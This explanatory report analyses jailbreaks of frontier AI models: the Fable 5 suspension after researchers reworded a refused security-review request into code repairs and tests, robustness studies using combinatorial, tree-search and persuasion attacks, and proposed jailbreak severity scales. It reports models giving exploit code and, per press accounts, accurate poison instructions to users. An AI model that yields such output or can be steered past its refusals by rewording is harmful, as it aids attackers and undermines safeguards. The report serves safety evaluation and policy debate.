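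The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., by Anthropic's account, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the restrictions soon after. Amazon did not confirm to the Examiner that it had tested Anthropic's models. A spokesman said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

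The government used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. This was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because the order as written left an American attacker free to use Amazon's technique. It also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users in cyber defence didn't need a jailbreak because their cybersecurity safeguards were already lifted. The order stopped the technique only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest and shut both models down.

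### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon's report was not public when the government acted on it. Outsiders know about its contents mainly from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

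By her account, the researchers assembled open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to repair the code instead, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that check whether the repairs work. She told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

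On 30 June, Anthropic gave a slightly more serious account, saying that the technique got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The two accounts are compatible, because a script that checks a repair often does so by trying the attack to see whether it fails. Moussouris told the Examiner that the scripts could become proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw is exploitable. But Anthropic had not mentioned exploit code in its 12 June statement, which described only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

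Moussouris wrote that asking for repairs and tests "is not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need models to do this. But she also described Fable 5 refusing the direct request and then doing much the same work after the researchers reworded it. That was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, though a small one, and Anthropic also treated it as a bypass. Her argument works better as a criticism of where Anthropic had put the boundary, since most of what the researchers obtained was work that no safeguard needed to block.

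Anthropic's later list of categories largely supports her. It classifies fixing known flaws as benign use and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. But it classifies exploit development as high-risk, and Anthropic wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so in the one case where Fable 5 wrote exploit code, it seems to have done something the classifiers were supposed to stop.

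Anthropic answered that the code gave an attacker nothing new. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities when tested on the same material, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* repeated these results but listed only Anthropic as a source. The results are still believable because the flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers, and Moussouris read the paper the same way.

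Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but a test on easy code could hardly have exposed them, because weaker models could find the same flaws. The more worrying possibility is that the same rewording would have got Fable 5 to find a flaw that no other model could. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reports testing this. Anthropic did say that it aims to block such "high-uplift" searches specifically, so its classifiers might have caught one even though they missed the easy cases.

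### The arguments over the order

The government never explained its case in detail, and Anthropic says the letter contained no specifics. The closest thing to an explanation comes from Axios's unnamed sources, including an administration official who said the government does not regard other models as national security threats because they fall below the bar set by Mythos. That is a reasonable reply to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. If a simple rewording defeats the safeguards, an official may worry less about what Amazon found than about what someone else would look for with the same trick.

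A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained of a "lack of seriousness" about the release. The source said Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic did argue at length that the finding was minor, and it announced no fix. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but did not repeat that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

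However, Anthropic does not seem to have ignored the report. Moussouris's wording suggests that Anthropic sent her the paper before the order, when nobody expected the government to step in. The company could not plausibly have trained and tested a new classifier in a day, let alone 90 minutes, so its only quick response was to withdraw the model. Whether it should have done so voluntarily depends on how likely the technique was to work on harder targets, which neither side has shown publicly.

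Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier. Testers have found narrow jailbreaks in every major model, which supports this argument. But a government could act only on jailbreaks of models above a certain level of capability, which is roughly what the official described to Axios, and most models would then be unaffected. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

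Moussouris argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Security teams find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She also expected foreign and open-weight models beyond the reach of US controls to match Fable 5 within months. She saw the order as repeating a mistake in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, whose 2013 rules on "intrusion software" unintentionally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She had helped to renegotiate the agreement afterwards.

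Moussouris's view carries weight because she had read the paper, but Anthropic chose her to read it, and she campaigned for lifting the order. CyberScoop reported that dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter urging the administration to "Free Fable". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued the model but weak evidence of how serious Amazon's finding was.

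Senator Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order. He said the administration had often been willing to weaken export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Amazon's call is enough to explain the order's timing, but it doesn't rule out other motives. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", since companies would now clear powerful models with the White House before releasing them.

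### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic and the government negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. According to GovCon Wire, citing CNN, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to coordination between Anthropic and government bodies. CyberScoop described an agreement with the Commerce Department to redeploy the models with new guardrails and classifiers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

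Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It did not publish the number of attempts behind the percentage. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that it could not be fixed. But she seems to have been right about the effect on defenders, since Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

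A block rate of 99% is less protective than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.99^*n*

which passes one half at 69 attempts. In practice the true rate is below 1%, repeated attempts with the same wording tend to fail together, and each blocked request tells Anthropic something about the person sending it. The figure also covers only one technique. It doesn't show how often the classifier would stop a variation that Amazon's researchers had not tried.

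The fallback also limits what the fix achieves. When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just reported could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, someone repeating Amazon's experiment would probably get similar results from the weaker model. The new classifier therefore makes little difference when flaws are easy to find. It is useful mainly for keeping Fable 5 away from code whose flaws Opus 4.8 can't find, but Amazon's report, as Moussouris describes it, contained no evidence of a problem with such code.

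Anthropic also wrote that researchers from CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. But the judgement appears in a company announcement, not a CAISI report, and the announcement doesn't say what the researchers tried or whether they broke anything.

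Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### Tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 since the return

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the new classifier was in place, as part of the comparison that put the cost of breaking it above $14,000. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the researchers combined 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, such as role-play framings, encodings and false claims of authority, into complete attacks. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, or cyber.

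Researchers tested 1,000 random attack combinations and 500 expert-designed ones. None was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert-designed ones succeeded against Grok 4.5. Opus 4.8 also withstood them all, which is reassuring because it handles Fable 5's blocked requests.

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 sampled combinations does not rule them out. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 0.4% of combinations could still work. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, Fable 5 could have several hundred thousand universal jailbreaks. The result does show that a low-effort search is unlikely to find one quickly, which matches what Anthropic had claimed for its safeguards.

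FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker rewrites a prompt after seeing how the model responds. These were the most successful attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence that covers Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used an uncensored AI model to attack each Claude model with 7,826 harmful requests. In the tree search, the attacking model drafted several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and developed the most promising. In the persuasion attack, it rewrote the request once, using a technique such as an appeal to authority, without adapting to the reply. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies rated the answer harmful.

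| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, all subjects | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attack success rate, cybersecurity only | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Share of attack prompts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting answered prompts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting answered prompts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

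The figures support Anthropic's launch comparison of Fable 5 with older models, especially in cybersecurity, and are consistent with the outside partner's finding about single messages. Fable 5 gave no harmful cybersecurity answers in response to persuasion or to fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play. Franco tried those disguises nearly 47,000 times across all subjects.

Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from not answering. It gave no reply to 44% of the attack prompts, and when it did reply, the attack worked almost as often as on Opus 4.8. A wide safety margin would produce this pattern, although Franco's data can't separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. Blocking a prompt prevents misuse as well as a well-judged refusal does, but a filter that blocks this readily will also stop more harmless requests from ordinary users.

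Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was easier to jailbreak overall than Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Its largest losses were to persuasion, on subjects such as white-collar crime and psychological manipulation. On psychological manipulation, 45.6% of all attempts succeeded. It remained strong in cybersecurity, one of the areas for which Anthropic had built Fable 5's classifiers, and was slightly better than Fable 5 on child safety. Franco has no separate category for chemical or biological weapons, so the study provides little evidence about the risks in those areas that most concern Anthropic.

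The drop in robustness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be partly an artefact of the testing. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, with a newer attacking model, and did not run the newer attacker against Fable 5. A stronger attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success of both methods about equally, whereas the increase was far larger for persuasion. Franco claims only that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5, not by how much. No human has checked the judges' verdicts on a large scale. Even so, a company that chose Fable 5.1 because of Fable 5's record would be relying on results that the newer model may not match.

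## How to judge whether a jailbreak's output is dangerous

A screenshot of a jailbroken chatbot answering a forbidden question isn't enough to judge whether the answer is dangerous. Someone also has to establish whether the named model wrote the text, whether the text is accurate, whether it adds anything to what public sources and weaker models provide, whether it covers a whole task, and whether a novice could use it.

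Running the checks in this order saves work, because a failure usually makes the later ones unnecessary. A chemist doesn't need to assess an answer that came from a different model, and there is little point in comparing wrong instructions with a textbook. The early checks are also quicker and simpler. A developer can look up a conversation in minutes, but finding out what novices can do with an answer may take a laboratory and several months.

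### Authorship and accuracy

The developer of a hosted model can best tell which model wrote an answer because it keeps records of conversations. Anthropic used its records to argue that Fable 5 had not written some of the examples Pliny posted. Outsiders can only rerun a published prompt, and they may get a different answer because models generate text partly at random. Outsiders can check an open-weight model more easily because they can run the same copy with the same settings, but its developer has no records of private use.

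A chatbot that searches the web may also have copied its answer from a page it found. The text would then be genuine output, but already public.

Checking accuracy takes a specialist, and some subjects are easier to check than others. A security researcher can run exploit code on an isolated machine to see whether it works, but a chemist can't normally make a nerve agent to test a recipe. The best available check for the recipe is to read the instructions and look for mistakes, which will catch obvious errors but may miss a fault that would appear only in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published even this weaker check for the sarin answers that testers reported from Claude and Kimi.

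High attack success rates, such as those Cisco reported, don't show that a jailbreak's output is accurate. A grader, often another AI model, can recognise that an answer looks like weapon instructions without being able to determine whether the instructions would work.

Answers that are right only some of the time are hard to rate. Suppose a jailbroken model suggests ten possible flaws in a program and only one is real. An expert can test all ten and keep the real one, but a novice can't tell which one is real. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks lowers the score in such cases, because the attacker has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

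### What the answer adds to other sources

The next step is to compare the answer with what an attacker could already get from books, search engines, criminal marketplaces and other AI models. This is fairly easy for hacking. Anthropic did it by running weaker models on the material from Amazon's report. Anyone with a few accounts could have repeated the test if the report had been public.

The comparison is less clear for weapons, because a fact may be in a library and still be hard for a novice to find, and even harder to tell apart from wrong versions. A model that gathers scattered facts, puts them in order and answers follow-up questions gives some uplift even if all of those facts were already public. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create new risks in this way or only make existing information easier to find.

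Attackers can use a chatbot in a serious attack and gain little from it. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that members of the Islamist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl thought a good book on motorcycles would probably have helped them just as much.

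The result also depends on which other sources the tester compares the jailbroken model with. A tester who uses only a search engine will usually find more uplift than one who also includes open-weight models with their refusals removed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry. Until developers agree on one, a claim that an answer "adds nothing new" means little without a list of the sources used for comparison.

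### Whole tasks and the skill of the user

Building a weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack requires a series of good answers, so a tester should list the stages of the task before testing, try the jailbreak on each one, and report which failed. A tester who chooses the stages afterwards can too easily leave out those where the model refused or gave a vague reply.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes part of a jailbreak's danger as its "depth", meaning whether it works for a single message, a longer conversation, or an agent that carries out many steps by itself. Citing Anthropic's model card, it reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a single-message jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agentic work within days. The extension took the jailbreak from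 something that could have produced one forbidden answer much closer to something that could help with a whole attack, though Anthropic described the extended version only as progress towards a universal jailbreak.

An incomplete answer can still be dangerous if it supplies the one step an attacker lacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, an article in AI Frontiers, warns that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk subjects remain a threat. The danger is most plausible with a skilled group that already has materials and equipment and is stuck on one problem.

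Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a model is right about each step 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 steps of a procedure are right is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

An expert would notice and correct many mistakes in a model's instructions, but a novice probably wouldn't, and might not know which step had failed. Written instructions also leave out much of what people learn by doing laboratory work, so an expert who calls an answer accurate hasn't shown that a novice could use it. The most direct test is to give novices a model and a realistic but safe task, and count how many succeed.

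### A laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to use AI models or to rely on the internet without them (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

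Four participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five (6.6%) of those with only the internet. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the trial provided no evidence that the models helped novices complete the whole process.

The study was too small, however, to rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to about 6 points higher, which would be nearly double the rate without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, the study would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

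The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were also compatible with the models slightly reducing success. The models may have helped people get further through the work without helping many of them finish it.

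The trial is the best available evidence on whether accurate text gives a novice practical ability, and it is a useful check on written tests. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss beat human experts on written questions about biological threats, but a high score may not lead to success in the lab.

The participants used models from mid-2025, and newer models may be considerably more helpful. The trial also tested novices working for a limited time, not trained biologists or a determined group with years to spend. No similar trial of 2026 models appears to be public. Developers that rely on the result to play down a jailbreak of a current model are therefore assuming that a year of progress has made little difference.

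### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and pathogens

Hong and colleagues gave AI models to volunteers who did not want to hurt anyone. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users, whose intentions were less clear, had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that some had received detailed answers. Pearl dates these requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder writes that they had been coming in since then. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons.

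The report offers more evidence than most public jailbreak claims because it describes an expert review. People familiar with the matter said experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". Employees said even high-school biology students could follow some of the step-by-step guides.

If the accounts are right, the answers pass the checks on authorship and accuracy. Some were step-by-step guides, so they may also have covered whole tasks, at least for simple poisons. But neither Pearl nor The Decoder mentions a comparison with public sources or reports that anyone made or used a poison. The employees' remark about students was an opinion about how clear the text was, and Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason to treat it with caution. Mixing a simple poison may take much less skill than growing a virus, though, so the trial is a poor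 guide to the requests that OpenAI described as the majority.

The Journal relied heavily on unnamed current and former employees, along with policy advisers and researchers. The word "some" could mean three answers or a hundred, and outsiders can't read the exchanges. Neither account says these users jailbroke ChatGPT. If they simply asked, then refusal training and whatever monitors were running failed, and that is worse than a failure that took a skilled attacker to cause.

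The Decoder, citing the Journal, adds that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic responses after GPT-5's release, yet that autumn OpenAI lowered the risk rating it had given the model as a precaution at launch. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The concern is legitimate, since doctors and toxicologists have ordinary reasons to ask about poisons, but the Journal's sources evidently thought OpenAI had given it too much weight.

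OpenAI banned the users, so it detected at least some of the misuse. It did not notify the authorities, and the law did not require it to. It said it refers cases to the police when it judges them to be credible, real-world dangers. The Journal also paraphrased OpenAI as saying it could "identify and disrupt" attempts to get harmful biological information. Banning a user after an accurate answer prevents further questions, but if the answer is a short poison recipe, it may be all the person needs.

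### Why outsiders often can't publish their evidence

OpenAI could review those exchanges because it had them. A hobbyist or security firm that gets an alarming answer can't publish it without risking the harm it is warning about. The usual solution is to blur the text, but then readers can't check whether it is accurate, new or complete. The hobbyist or firm may also withhold the prompt so that others can't use it, but then readers can't check which model wrote the answer.

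A responsible finder can still publish the number of attempts and failures, the stages of the task that the answers covered, and a named expert's verdict, which would help readers without helping an attacker. The finder could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full conversation, a short string that doesn't reveal the text but would later show whether anyone had altered it. The launch-week posts on GPT-5, gpt-oss and Fable 5 included little of this.

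Confidential review is the main alternative, which makes the choice of reviewer important. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose to read Amazon's report, said the company was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic reposted by Willison (2026). That makes her opinion more credible, but other experts couldn't read the report and challenge her assessment.

Developers offer private channels as well. One stated aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to give people one legitimate place to report publicly available jailbreaks, and the company has since opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A report sent this way can include the whole conversation. The developer then decides how serious the jailbreak is, usually in private. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November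 2026), much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the severity scale it had been developing with its industry partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates jailbreaks that help with hacking on five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). It turns several of the checks above into scores on four axes.

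| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Results that scanners or other public models can already produce | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many distinct offensive tasks |
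| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | A technique that is already public |

Anthropic scores a jailbreak's capability gain, which concerns expertise in hacking, separately from its ease of weaponization, which concerns expertise in getting answers from AI models. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to a professional hacker but needs an exceptional prompter to run it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

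The evaluator adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so the scale works roughly like a logarithm. This helps to explain why it adds the scores. If one extra point on any axis multiplies the seriousness by some factor *b*, then for scores *G*, *B*, *W* and *D*,

*b*^(*G* + *B* + *W* + *D*) = *b*^*G* × *b*^*B* × *b*^*W* × *b*^*D*

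Adding points therefore amounts to multiplying the gain from a jailbreak by its reach and its ease of use. Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit", and nobody has measured *b*, so the equation illustrates the logic but can't predict damage.

A zero for capability gain would not bring the sum down to zero, because it contributes *b*^0, which is 1. A famous prompt that worked instantly on every subject could score high on the other three axes even if it produced only textbook material. Anthropic has a separate rule to prevent this. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

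*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples of the rule. Anthropic rates a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a jailbreak that produces a simple database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0, even if the jailbreak works easily.

The total sets a minimum level, which evaluators can raise if they think the formula understates the danger. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, that it becomes worse when combined with other known weaknesses, and that a single output is serious by itself, such as one revealing a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

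### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the effect of timing with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in very widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find the flaw, and scores that event at different dates.

In the versions set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker something unavailable elsewhere. Capability gain would therefore be high, and the other axes would count. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, because Anthropic gives no points for a single vulnerability. But evaluators could still raise the level, since a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the stated reasons to do so.

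In the present-day version, the model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it. Capability gain is therefore zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Log4Shell is still just as serious on an unpatched server, but the score is lower because the jailbreak no longer gives the attacker anything new.

The baseline moves because the rating is meant to measure uplift. A jailbreak of a well-protected model can therefore drop to CJS-0 when another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The rating is then correct about the extra danger from that one jailbreak, but it makes the developer's failure look trivial just when attackers have more options than before.

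The scale also covers only cyber misuse, and its axes would have to change before anyone could apply it to chemistry or biology. Its highest score for capability gain requires output that matches an expert or greatly speeds one up, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards focus on help to people with only basic scientific training. Evaluators have no equivalent of a vulnerability scanner for testing whether weapon instructions are new or work. A CJS rating therefore can't settle the disputes over sarin.

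### Who should do the grading

Anthropic drafted the scale soon after the government took Fable 5 offline because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could produce the same results as Amazon's technique, so the capability gain would probably be zero and the finding would be CJS-0. The rule is reasonable, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in it.

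Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the general objection that a scale the evaluated companies own and maintain will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor's rating of its own flaws. It would prefer a common scale maintained by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security standards and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that scoring project, so this recommendation isn't disinterested either, but the objection to company-owned scales doesn't depend on the recommendation.

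Anthropic's rule that evaluators can only raise a score limits one form of leniency. Leniency in the initial scores matters more, and the rule doesn't limit it. Someone at the company still has to decide which public tools count as comparable and whether an output would really help an expert.

Resilient Cyber also draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. CVSS scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does, and the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using them to set repair deadlines. Similarly, the same jailbreak could be harmless in a customer-service chatbot but disastrous in an agent with access to a company's live systems. Anthropic's axes don't account for that difference, so the organisation using the model has to assess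 it, and Resilient Cyber expects most organisations not to.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of the scale, which several developers share. Its four components resemble Anthropic's axes. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), a jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it leaves the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards. The capability gain score also sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. The Forum stresses that a score of zero means developers should handle the jailbreak through their ordinary policies, not that it is harmless. Rival companies can check one another's ratings, which is better than one company grading itself, but they all benefit from a scale that makes jailbreaks look mild.

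Companies that pay for or sell jailbreak research have the opposite incentive. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each technique from 0 to 10, weighting the share of vendors affected at 25%, the share of models at 15%, flexibility across subjects at 30% and the output at 30%. None of these measures uplift. A technique that worked on every vendor, model and subject would score at least 7 whatever the quality of its answers, and could reach 10 with material from an ordinary textbook. On Anthropic's scale, a cyber jailbreak of that kind would be CJS-0. 0DIN's score is a reasonable measure of how many systems share a weakness, but it doesn't measure danger.

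CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, assess each reported jailbreak. They would reproduce it with variations, test it on models across the industry, and rate its universality, its depth, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could obtain the technique. This process would cover all kinds of weapons, and officials could examine material that nobody should publish. It would also have shown whether Amazon's technique worked on harder targets, which was the main open question about it. But outsiders would have to trust an assessment they couldn't read, from a government that had already restricted one model without explaining its evidence.

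## Why pre-launch testing misses what the public finds

Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5. Outsiders announced jailbreaks of both models within days of launch. Even careful testers can miss jailbreaks, because a few thousand hours is little compared with the effort that follows a popular launch, and outsiders can attack subjects and parts of the system that testers weren't asked to try.

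### What zero finds in 1,000 hours can support

A result of zero finds in 1,000 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. For a test of any length *T*, the upper limit is about 3 / *T*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 10,000 people each tried for an hour after the launch, they would find up to

10,000 × 3 / 1,000 = 30

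universal jailbreaks. Thirty is the upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But 10,000 is a small crowd for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and if they all started at once they would match the whole 1,000-hour bounty in six minutes.

The bounty result supports a developer's claim that universal jailbreaks are hard for people like the testers to find. If such people needed 100 hours on average to find one, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be about 1 in 22,000. To claim with 95% confidence that 10,000 hours of public effort would produce fewer than one on average, the developer would need about 30,000 hours of testing without finding one.

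Unlike an upper limit, a best guess depends on what one believed before the test. Someone who initially thought every rate equally plausible should now put the chance of at least one universal jailbreak in 10,000 public hours after launch at 10,000 / 11,000, or about 91%. A standard alternative starting assumption, which gives more weight to low rates, lowers this to about 70%.

All of this assumes that the rate stays constant, that the public is as skilled as the testers, and that attempts are independent of one another. Anthropic's early work on classifiers is a good test of these assumptions because the company ran a private bounty and then a public challenge of about the same size.

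### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty and public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty in which Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden CBRN questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten. No participant got all ten, even when the researchers accepted answers with half the detail of an unrestricted model's. When they required detail similar to that model's, no one got more than six.

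The participants still extracted some harmful information, so the classifiers did not stop every narrow jailbreak. The test's length is also less certain than the usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" suggests. From usage logs and participants' own reports, the researchers made a central estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, starting with Valen Tagliabue, the HackAPrompt winner. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had to give the model parts of the answer to pass the last question.

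| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | Open to anyone, 339 counted |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Money | Up to $15,000 on offer | $55,000 paid to four people |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

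The two results are compatible. By the rule of three, zero finds in 3,000 hours allow up to 3.7 in the next 3,700, and participants found one or two. The same calculation also works in reverse. If the true rate was one find per 3,700 hours, the chance that the bounty would produce none was

*e*^(−3,000 / 3,700) ≈ 0.44

so the bounty could easily have come out the same way against a system that the public would break within a week. Using the researchers' central estimate of 4,720 hours, the chance is still 28%.

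The two systems probably weren't equally hard to break, which weakens this comparison. The bounty prototype was designed mainly for robustness and refused too many harmless requests to be practical as a product. Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and trained it to block chemical-weapons information. The public challenge was about chemical weapons, so it presumably used something close to this version. If so, the bounty tested a stricter system than Anthropic could have sold, which is a general problem with testing prototypes.

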